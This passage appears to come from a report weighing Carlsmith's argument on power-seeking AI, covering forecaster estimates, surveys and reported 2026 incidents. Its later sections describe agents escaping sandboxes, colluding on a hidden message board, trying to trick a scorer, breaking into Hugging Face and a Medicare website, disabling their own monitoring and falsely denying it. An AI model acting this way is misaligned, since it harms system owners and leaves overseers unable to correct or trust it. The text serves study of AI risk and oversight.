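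*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models what happens to someone whose adviser gains influence over time. It measures the person's loss at time *t* as

what they could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve now

Both terms use the person's original goals, so the adviser can't improve the score by talking them into wanting something else. In the model, growing influence reduces what the person can secure without relying on the adviser's messages, even if their goals stay the same. For example, a farmer who could earn $60,000 alone might earn $80,000 with an AI that plans her planting. She is better off by the measure above, but if she has forgotten how to plan and would now earn only $20,000 without the AI, she has little bargaining power when the terms for using it change.

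### Owners and voters

People might keep formal control even if nobody needs their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson adds that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If they do, competition between copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. People with money would also decide which cultural products sell.

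Kulveit answers that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that income can belong to someone in name only. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings could spend the customs their officials collected, but today's king has no real say over the money collected in his name. Similarly, a government's AI might serve the government as an institution while the humans in charge merely approve its decisions. Davidson asks why those humans wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals.

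A commenter on Davidson's post objects that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. This is a fair objection to treating the monarchy as an example of gradual, peaceful loss. It is weaker evidence that formal control is safe, because Charles had the crown and the law courts, and neither saved him once Parliament had the stronger army.

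Even if Davidson is right about ownership, most people could still lose nearly everything, because shares are very unevenly distributed. He agrees that his argument points towards a world where a small number of owners and officials hold the power. The claim that all humans lose control to AI would then be false, but people who owned no shares would still have little power.

People may also refuse to go along with this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. Historically, people have organized against changes that threatened them, and he expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. He is right that the scenario includes too little politics. But how much resistance could achieve depends on when it happens. In the imagined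 country, a month-long strike at the start costs the government fifteen times the share of its revenue that the same strike would after fifteen years of automation.

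## How reviewers and forecasters disagree about the numbers

Carlsmith's estimates of 40% for the disempowerment step (premise 5) and 95% for the catastrophe step were one person's rough guesses. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen other people to read his report and give their own estimates, which ranged from under 1% to 95% for the disempowerment step. A group of superforecasters later answered the same questions and put that step at 5%. These figures date from 2021 to 2023, so they still help show where people disagree, but they aren't current odds.

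### The reviewers' estimates

The reviewers included Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Soares and Thorstad. The others were the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

The table's second column shows the product of each person's answers to the first four premises. The "all six" column gives the overall figure each person reported, which doesn't always equal the product of their separate answers.

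| Reviewer | Premises 1–4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | All six | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 47% | 95% | 98% | 65% | People could miss a suitable warning in many ways |
| Anonymous 1 | 3.6% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Warnings and feedback should prevent very harmful failures |
| Lifland | 39% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Too many actors would all have to stay safe |
| Wallace | 2.3% | 75% | blank | 2% | Learning to build such systems probably means learning how their goals work |
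| Nanda | 14% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Biases, and not only costs and benefits, will drive deployment |
| Levinstein | 25% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Aligned AI may help people, but people may also give power away |
| Tarsney | 8.8% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Perhaps people should have empowered the systems anyway |
| Carlsmith | 13.5% | 40% | 95% | 5% | Things would look dire, but the world might still respond |
| Garfinkel | 1.8% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | The case that most goals lead to power-seeking is weak |
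| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Correction is fairly easy, and the systems' values may be only slightly wrong |
| Thorstad | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Permanent disempowerment is very unlikely |
| Anonymous 2 | incomplete | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | Human misuse of AI may provide the warnings |
| Soares | none given | none given | none given | above 77% | Few failures will be both huge and survivable |

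As a group, the reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premise 5. Eleven of them gave a figure for it, with a median of 50%, compared with his 40%. But seven of the twelve put the total risk below his 5%.

Soares gave one figure, 95%, for everything between a hard alignment problem and existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe requires premise 5, his probability for that premise alone must be at least 95%. Wallace left premise 6 blank, so his 2% is an estimate of disempowerment rather than existential catastrophe.

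Anonymous 2 probably misread premise 6. The question was whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe if it had already happened, so an answer far below 0.1% would mean that disempowerment is almost never catastrophic. The reviewer may have been estimating the chance of a catastrophe happening at all.

Reviewers may have had different outcomes in mind. Garfinkel found it hard to give a probability because he couldn't tell which outcomes counted as permanent disempowerment. A world where AI had killed or imprisoned everyone clearly did, but he was unsure about the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that the answer would depend on whether the copies were human and on how deliberately people had let them take over. He also considered people disempowered if they were not persecuted but lacked resources they could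 otherwise have had, especially on a cosmic scale. Two reviewers who expected the same future could therefore give different probabilities if only one of them counted people living comfortably but confined to Earth as disempowered.

### What a high answer to premise 5 means

Anonymous 1 gave premise 5 a probability of 90%, close to Kokotajlo's 95%, but was one of the optimists. This reviewer expected warnings to prevent high-impact failures and gave premise 4 only 10%. Aschenbrenner gave premise 4 65% and premise 5 20%. Assuming the first three premises, their chances of disempowerment are

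Anonymous 1: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

Aschenbrenner: 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13

So Anonymous 1 thought disempowerment less likely than Aschenbrenner did, despite an answer to premise 5 that was more than four times as high.

It is reasonable to hold both beliefs. Someone who expects people to catch problems early would learn from $1 trillion of damage that their defences are much worse than expected and might fail again. Aschenbrenner expected expensive failures even in a world that copes well, so he would learn much less from such damage. Wallace, who gave the 75% figure, also had a low overall estimate, since he saw only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070.

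### The superforecasters

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They worked alone at first. The company then put the questions on a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023. The table gives the medians.

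| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six, as reported | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

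The medians for the last two premises fell a lot between the two rounds. The discussion may have changed people's minds, but the newcomers may also have started with lower estimates.

The 40% for premise 6 is a particularly poor guide to what the group thought, because the first-round median was 20% among the AI experts and about 97% among the others. Some of the low answers look like the mistake that Anonymous 2 may have made. One expert gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three premises, but 15% for all six together. If the separate answers were conditional, they would imply 0.4% for all six. The expert may instead have been estimating how likely each event was to happen at all.

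### Where the difference comes from

For the first four premises, Carlsmith and the superforecasters end up close together:

Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

Superforecasters: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 0.104

For the last two premises, they are far apart:

Carlsmith: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Superforecasters: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives about 5.1% for Carlsmith and 0.2% for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 25. The first four premises contribute a factor of 1.3 to that ratio and the last two contribute a factor of 19, with premise 5 alone accounting for a factor of 8. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6, their total would still have been about 0.5%, a tenth of his.

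So nearly all of the difference comes from the last two steps, but the estimates for the earlier steps agree closely partly by coincidence. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a 42% chance of all being true, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave premise 4 a much lower probability than he did, which cancelled this out. They were more worried than he was that people would build dangerous systems, but much less worried about everything that might follow.

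The superforecasters' own estimate of the chance that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. Carlsmith's estimate was only five times that 1%. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though over a much longer period.

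In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith explains why these results changed his views only a little. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he didn't know how far to trust the bare numbers on such long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He also sees premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

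But he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, since higher forecasts would have made him more confident and it would be inconsistent to ignore lower ones. He also concedes that good forecasters may be better mainly at weighing the considerations, and that skill might not show in their written arguments. His failure to find those arguments persuasive is therefore weaker evidence against their numbers than it first seems.

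### Do six premises make the total too low?

Soares objects to the six-premise form itself, which he thinks invites what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. If you give every premise 50%, the same evidence yields 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. When they estimate premise 5, they should imagine a world that has already built misaligned systems and suffered enormous damage from them.

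Carlsmith's report also contains a shorter version of the argument, which *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reproduces:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
3. Deployed misaligned systems will disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

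Soares gives these premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's overall estimate is still about 5%. If he kept his earlier 65% and 40% for the first two, the third would have to be about 20%. The unchanged estimate suggests that the number of steps didn't make it low, although he may have chosen the new figures to fit the old answer.

Carlsmith thinks three premises are close to the minimum. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it, and a reasonable person could be unsure about each separately. He also thinks nearly every story of AI catastrophe includes $1 trillion of damage and full disempowerment, so the longer version doesn't leave out many routes. He accepts that a fast take-off or a generally incompetent civilization could make several premises true together, but the difficulty of alignment seems to him mostly unrelated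 to when AI arrives.

The answers give the objection some support. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' total was also higher than the product of their medians. This is weaker evidence, because the medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median total.

Soares's remedy is to also write down a chain of requirements for survival. If survival needs three things and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%. Carlsmith answers that survival might not need all of them. For example, a research community that isn't very competent could still succeed if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. He is right that each requirement has to be necessary, but the same is true of the steps in his own argument. Someone who answers 50% to every question would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe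 from Carlsmith's chain and 87.5% from the survival chain.

### How would people reach safety?

Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe could happen, and wanted people to ask how the world could become safe. Good players of strategy board games look for "win conditions", positions from which winning is likely. For AI, a win condition would be a state in which hardly anyone could still build a misaligned system that disempowered humanity. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down, use safer AI to police dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

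He thinks Carlsmith's wording leads readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, trying to take over. That makes it easy to underestimate the effect of many developers taking risks year after year. Suppose ten developers each deploy one system a year, and each system has a 0.5% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment. After 20 years, if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has done so is

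1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A reader who pictured a single deployment would give an answer near 0.5%. The true risk in this example could be lower if developers learned from each other's mistakes, or if an early system made the world safer for later ones.

Carlsmith replied that asking for a good future would bring in too many other problems, such as misuse of AI and nuclear war. But he agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland's point is strongest when limited to that requirement. In principle, premise 5 already covers every developer, because it is true if any of the power-seeking succeeds, but Lifland worries that people answer an easier question than the one stated.

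Lifland gave all six premises together 30%, and any existential catastrophe involving AI 35–40%.

### Months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion would reduce disagreement, as it should if people disagreed because they hadn't heard each other's reasons. This was the project with eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, while the median sceptic spent 80.

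At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events they could check by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best cruxes would on average close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of harmful power-seeking. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

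The institute looked for such events more systematically in another project. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100.

One of the most informative questions was whether AI systems would take away people's basic rights by 2030, for instance by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Knowing the answer to that question would have only about 3.6% of the value of knowing the final answer. The most informative question in the comparison, about large numbers of deaths from AI and an ineffective response, reached 6.3%. Such evidence can help, but no single event on the list would settle the argument.

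The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. After eight weeks of discussion, they had not settled which of these historical patterns fitted AI.

### Newer surveys

Most surveys of AI risk combine all the premises in one question. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the most general wording, which 1,321 researchers answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Across three wordings, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

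We can infer little about premise 5 from an answer of 5%, because the person who gave it could think dangerous systems are likely but usually containable, or unlikely but almost impossible to stop. The word "severe" might also lead people to exclude a future in which humans lived well but had no power.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard, surveyed before a talk on the subject. These people had chosen to attend, and their question was slightly different. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Several of them added that permanent disempowerment needn't be a catastrophe, so even this group didn't agree on what they were estimating.

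Estimates also depend on the format of the question. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Very small figures, like Thorstad's 0.00002%, may therefore reflect how someone handles small numbers more than a precise belief.

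Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models Grace's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. The models' agreement therefore isn't evidence that 10% is right, and a reader who asked several chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts agree.

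Other recent forecasts cover deaths, which premise 5 doesn't require. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The experts thought serious harm on a smaller scale was much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

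Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to the question of correction. He asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.9 and AI safety researchers 1.3. People who agreed tended to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own and to know less about AI safety research.

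Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It might, but the link between knowledge and concern doesn't by itself show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people read about it. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent weeks on the arguments and still weren't persuaded.

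### Disagreement without a number

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most official summary of the evidence, gives no probability and reports that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible because they think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it is likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be. The report attributes the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

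Their definition of loss of control covers cases where getting control back is either impossible or "extremely costly", so it includes some disasters that people later reversed, which wouldn't satisfy premise 5. They also say that researchers lack detailed accounts of how the threat would develop and good estimates of how uncertain the forecasts are. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20% and says that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

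People who work in national security are divided too. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to the foreword, they couldn't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, reports that 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the highest level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. The survey closed before developers lost control of frontier models in cybersecurity incidents that year, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that those incidents would have influenced the answers.

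## Whether early failures will be noticed and acted on

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about whether people would get suitable warnings and act on them, and in 2021 they could rely on little except history and guesswork. Since then, AI agents have broken into a company and a government website, so we can look at who noticed and how they responded.

### How a warning shot would help

Carlsmith expects the first warnings to come from fairly weak systems. These systems are easier to stop. They are also worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they are more likely to misbehave where people can see it. Researchers can also look for such misbehavior by tempting a system to seek power in an environment they are confident they can control.

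He would be worried by an agent that lied to people, broke out of a contained environment, used resources without permission or manipulated its own reward signal, but not by a chatbot that got a fact wrong. The most worrying behaviour is acting well in tests while planning to seek power later, which requires a system that can tell a test from the real world.

Early warnings are better than late ones because they allow a more thorough response. Ten years is enough time for a research field to develop around a problem, while three months might be enough only for a product recall.

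In a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes, Ben Garfinkel took the optimistic view that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should see signs of it well before it can cause a catastrophe. They would then presumably not go on "creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". This view predicts both that people will notice the problem and that they will stop building such systems. Carlsmith finds the first prediction plausible but thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on the second, for three reasons.

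People can recognize a problem without being able to solve it, and they may apply a patch that only hides it. If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may teach it which lies those are.

The second is that more capable systems may give fewer warnings even if they are no better aligned. Suppose 1,000 agents would each take forbidden access if they expected to get away with it, and 80% of them misjudge the monitoring and try it where the developer can see. The developer sees 800 failures. The next 1,000 agents have the same inclinations, but only 5% misjudge the monitoring, so the developer sees 50. Training seems to have removed 94% of the problem, although the new agents are just as willing to take forbidden access. People might even conclude that the earlier agents misbehaved because they were less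 capable.

AI systems might also misbehave openly for only a very short time. Carlsmith suggests that understanding the benefits of power is closely related to understanding the downsides of getting caught. If so, systems could develop the second understanding soon after the first, even if AI progress as a whole was gradual.

Third, some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is lower than others do or accept it for the sake of profit or power. Carlsmith finds it plausible that people will one day use agents even though nearly all the world's cautious developers know that those agents seek power in some realistic situations. Cautious developers would then be under pressure to do the same.

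### What people did after earlier warnings

Carlsmith's main example of an inadequate response is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, when he wrote his report, the problem was still getting worse. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be more sudden and direct, and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

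His examples on the other side include nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of high-profile accidents. He thinks the cutback plausibly did more harm than good, so a frightened society can give up even a useful technology. But those countries could burn coal or gas instead, and it didn't matter much to them if France and China kept building reactors. With AI, a ban in nearly every country might not help if one remaining developer built a system that escaped.

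People have also avoided human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. This was a fairly easy test of restraint, because neither would give an army or a company much advantage. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison, and the norm against such editing survived.

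Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel because they do bring power. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more of them, in more countries, than there were by 2021. But the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands more after the world had seen what two bombs did to Japan. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons worked much better on countries that didn't yet have them than on the two that were racing each other.

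Both sides cite the Covid-19 pandemic. Aschenbrenner points to regulators who halted a vaccine over very rare side effects, while Soares thinks society failed to act on the pandemic's warning. They could both be right, because a regulator can halt a vaccine just by withholding permission, whereas preparing for the next pandemic means spending money for years to guard against something that may not happen.

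Gain-of-function research falls somewhere in between. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of this work. It lifted the pause three years later and introduced a new review process.

So warnings have worked best where stopping was cheap and a few holdouts did little harm. Stopping AI development would be expensive, and one holdout might cause a disaster. But an AI accident could be much more vivid than a slow rise in temperature, and only a few companies can build the most capable systems. These cases give some support to Carlsmith's worry, but none is similar enough to AI to be conclusive.

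### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began as an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had no permission to use the internet or contact the other agents.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs in May discovered that they could leave each other notes in a shared internal service, and found ways to reach the internet through it. In July, agents that couldn't solve their test problems started looking for the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board.

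The search led them to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Over several days they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access to some of the infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets.

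METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They had found a way to cheat within four hours, but after reading a paper about the test they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the extra work couldn't have improved their scores.

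Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using an AI-assisted monitoring system. Staff then closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had to run an open-weight model on its own computers because the safety filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

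Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Carlsmith suggested that harm from AI might be easier to trace than harm from carbon emissions. The harm was easier to trace in this case, but only because OpenAI looked for the connection and announced it.

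OpenAI had many more chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and saw others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' heavy activity crashed the shared service. The security team blocked one of the routes the agents had used. It also rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted its evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

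This is very close to Carlsmith's first reason. The team repaired the visible damage but didn't address whatever had led the agents to use a message board. The people handling the repair didn't yet know how important the board was, although colleagues had seen an agent using it more than a month earlier. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after another security alert and almost ten weeks after the first note.

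Some effects of the agents' work outlasted their access to Hugging Face. On 19 July, a model in a separate test found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make itself an administrator. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Replacing a stolen password doesn't undo that kind of learning, so OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack.

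OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had similar monitors at the time but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's claim was made in hindsight, about behaviour it already knew about, so it may overstate how well the system works. But if the claim is roughly right, a fairly ordinary precaution could have prevented the attack.

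The outside investigators can't confirm that claim. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and what repairs were planned. We therefore know much more from independent sources about why the agents attacked than about why people took so long to stop them.

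### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from one Australian government body, failed, and then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament.

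The agent could give the server instructions without a password. It read some internal files, created a small test file, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything, or kept access afterwards.

No one seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

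This incident did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but it gives more reason to doubt that early failures will be corrected. Nobody had to remove the agent from the server, because it apparently wasn't trying to stay. If it had tried, it would have had almost three months before the server's owner heard anything. OpenAI did look for old incidents and report this one, which a less careful developer might not have done.

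At this scale, even rare behaviour will keep causing incidents. If one run in a hundred million led to a break-in, a company would cause ten break-ins for every billion runs, and the owners of the websites might not know that it was testing anything.

### The cases OpenAI published

In September, OpenAI adopted a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour and published six reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says they included invented data, actions taken without permission and attempts to hide mistakes. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a further batch in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. By October, it had published 19 cases.

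ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from early October that bear directly on whether people can correct AI systems. In the first, an agent repairing a testing system turned off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor so that the code would match another version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

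Neither agent gained money or computing power. OpenAI caught both cases within weeks at most and published them on 20 October. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and each had treated a routine instruction as an excuse not to. OpenAI suggests that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too eager to finish its task, but says it has no satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain as eagerness. It might have been a lie or a careless summary of a long job, which would have very different implications for the future.

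Other companies have had similar trouble. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI has published an unusual amount about its failures, so its long list of them doesn't show that its agents are worse than anyone else's.

### Were the agents seeking power?

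The Hugging Face agents were power-seeking in a limited sense. They acquired control of servers and credentials that nobody meant them to have, because these would help them do something else. Some stopped working on their own problems and started collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like a small example of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't require an agent to want power for its own sake, or to want very much of it.

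But these agents were trying to get a good test score, and there is no sign that they planned to hold on to Hugging Face's servers once they had the score. Under Thorstad's distinction, they pursued power, but their behavior is poor evidence that agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

The Medicare agent is a weaker example. It took control of part of a server only long enough to collect some data. The October agents gained nothing except less supervision. If they wanted less supervision, that would be an early form of the most dangerous kind of power-seeking, because it weakens people's ability to correct everything else. If they were following instructions too literally, it wasn't power-seeking, but the monitors were just as useless in either case.

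None of these incidents comes close to the $1 trillion in damage required by Carlsmith's premise 4. If the Hugging Face attack cost $100 million to investigate and repair, a hypothetical figure, that would be one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor". More importantly, no agent ended up with anything that people had to bargain for or couldn't take back.

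People stopped the Hugging Face agents, but this doesn't show that they will also contain stronger systems. Stopping them took weeks, even though the agents were extremely conspicuous and mostly weren't hiding from people. They crashed a service, took thousands of recorded actions and discussed their plans in writing. They went to some trouble to fool the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

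The incidents also don't help much in deciding between the main views of premise 5. Clumsy early failures followed by a successful clean-up are what we would expect if people will contain dangerous AI, but also if the strongest systems will wait until they can win. The October cases would be more informative if anyone could establish why the agents acted as they did. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. That would be useful because an agent that misunderstood an instruction and one that wanted to avoid its monitor can leave the same evidence in the code.

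### What OpenAI changed

Carlsmith wants a response to address three causes: the difficulty of alignment, strong incentives and the number of actors. OpenAI has worked mainly on alignment, and has also tried to catch failures sooner.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. When one of the most serious alerts comes in, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have made a difference on 27 June, when the staff on call saw the alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases automatically.

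It is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from strangers. These changes address causes more directly than rebuilding a server does. But an agent could learn to stop only when it thinks a grader is watching, as in Carlsmith's example about lying.

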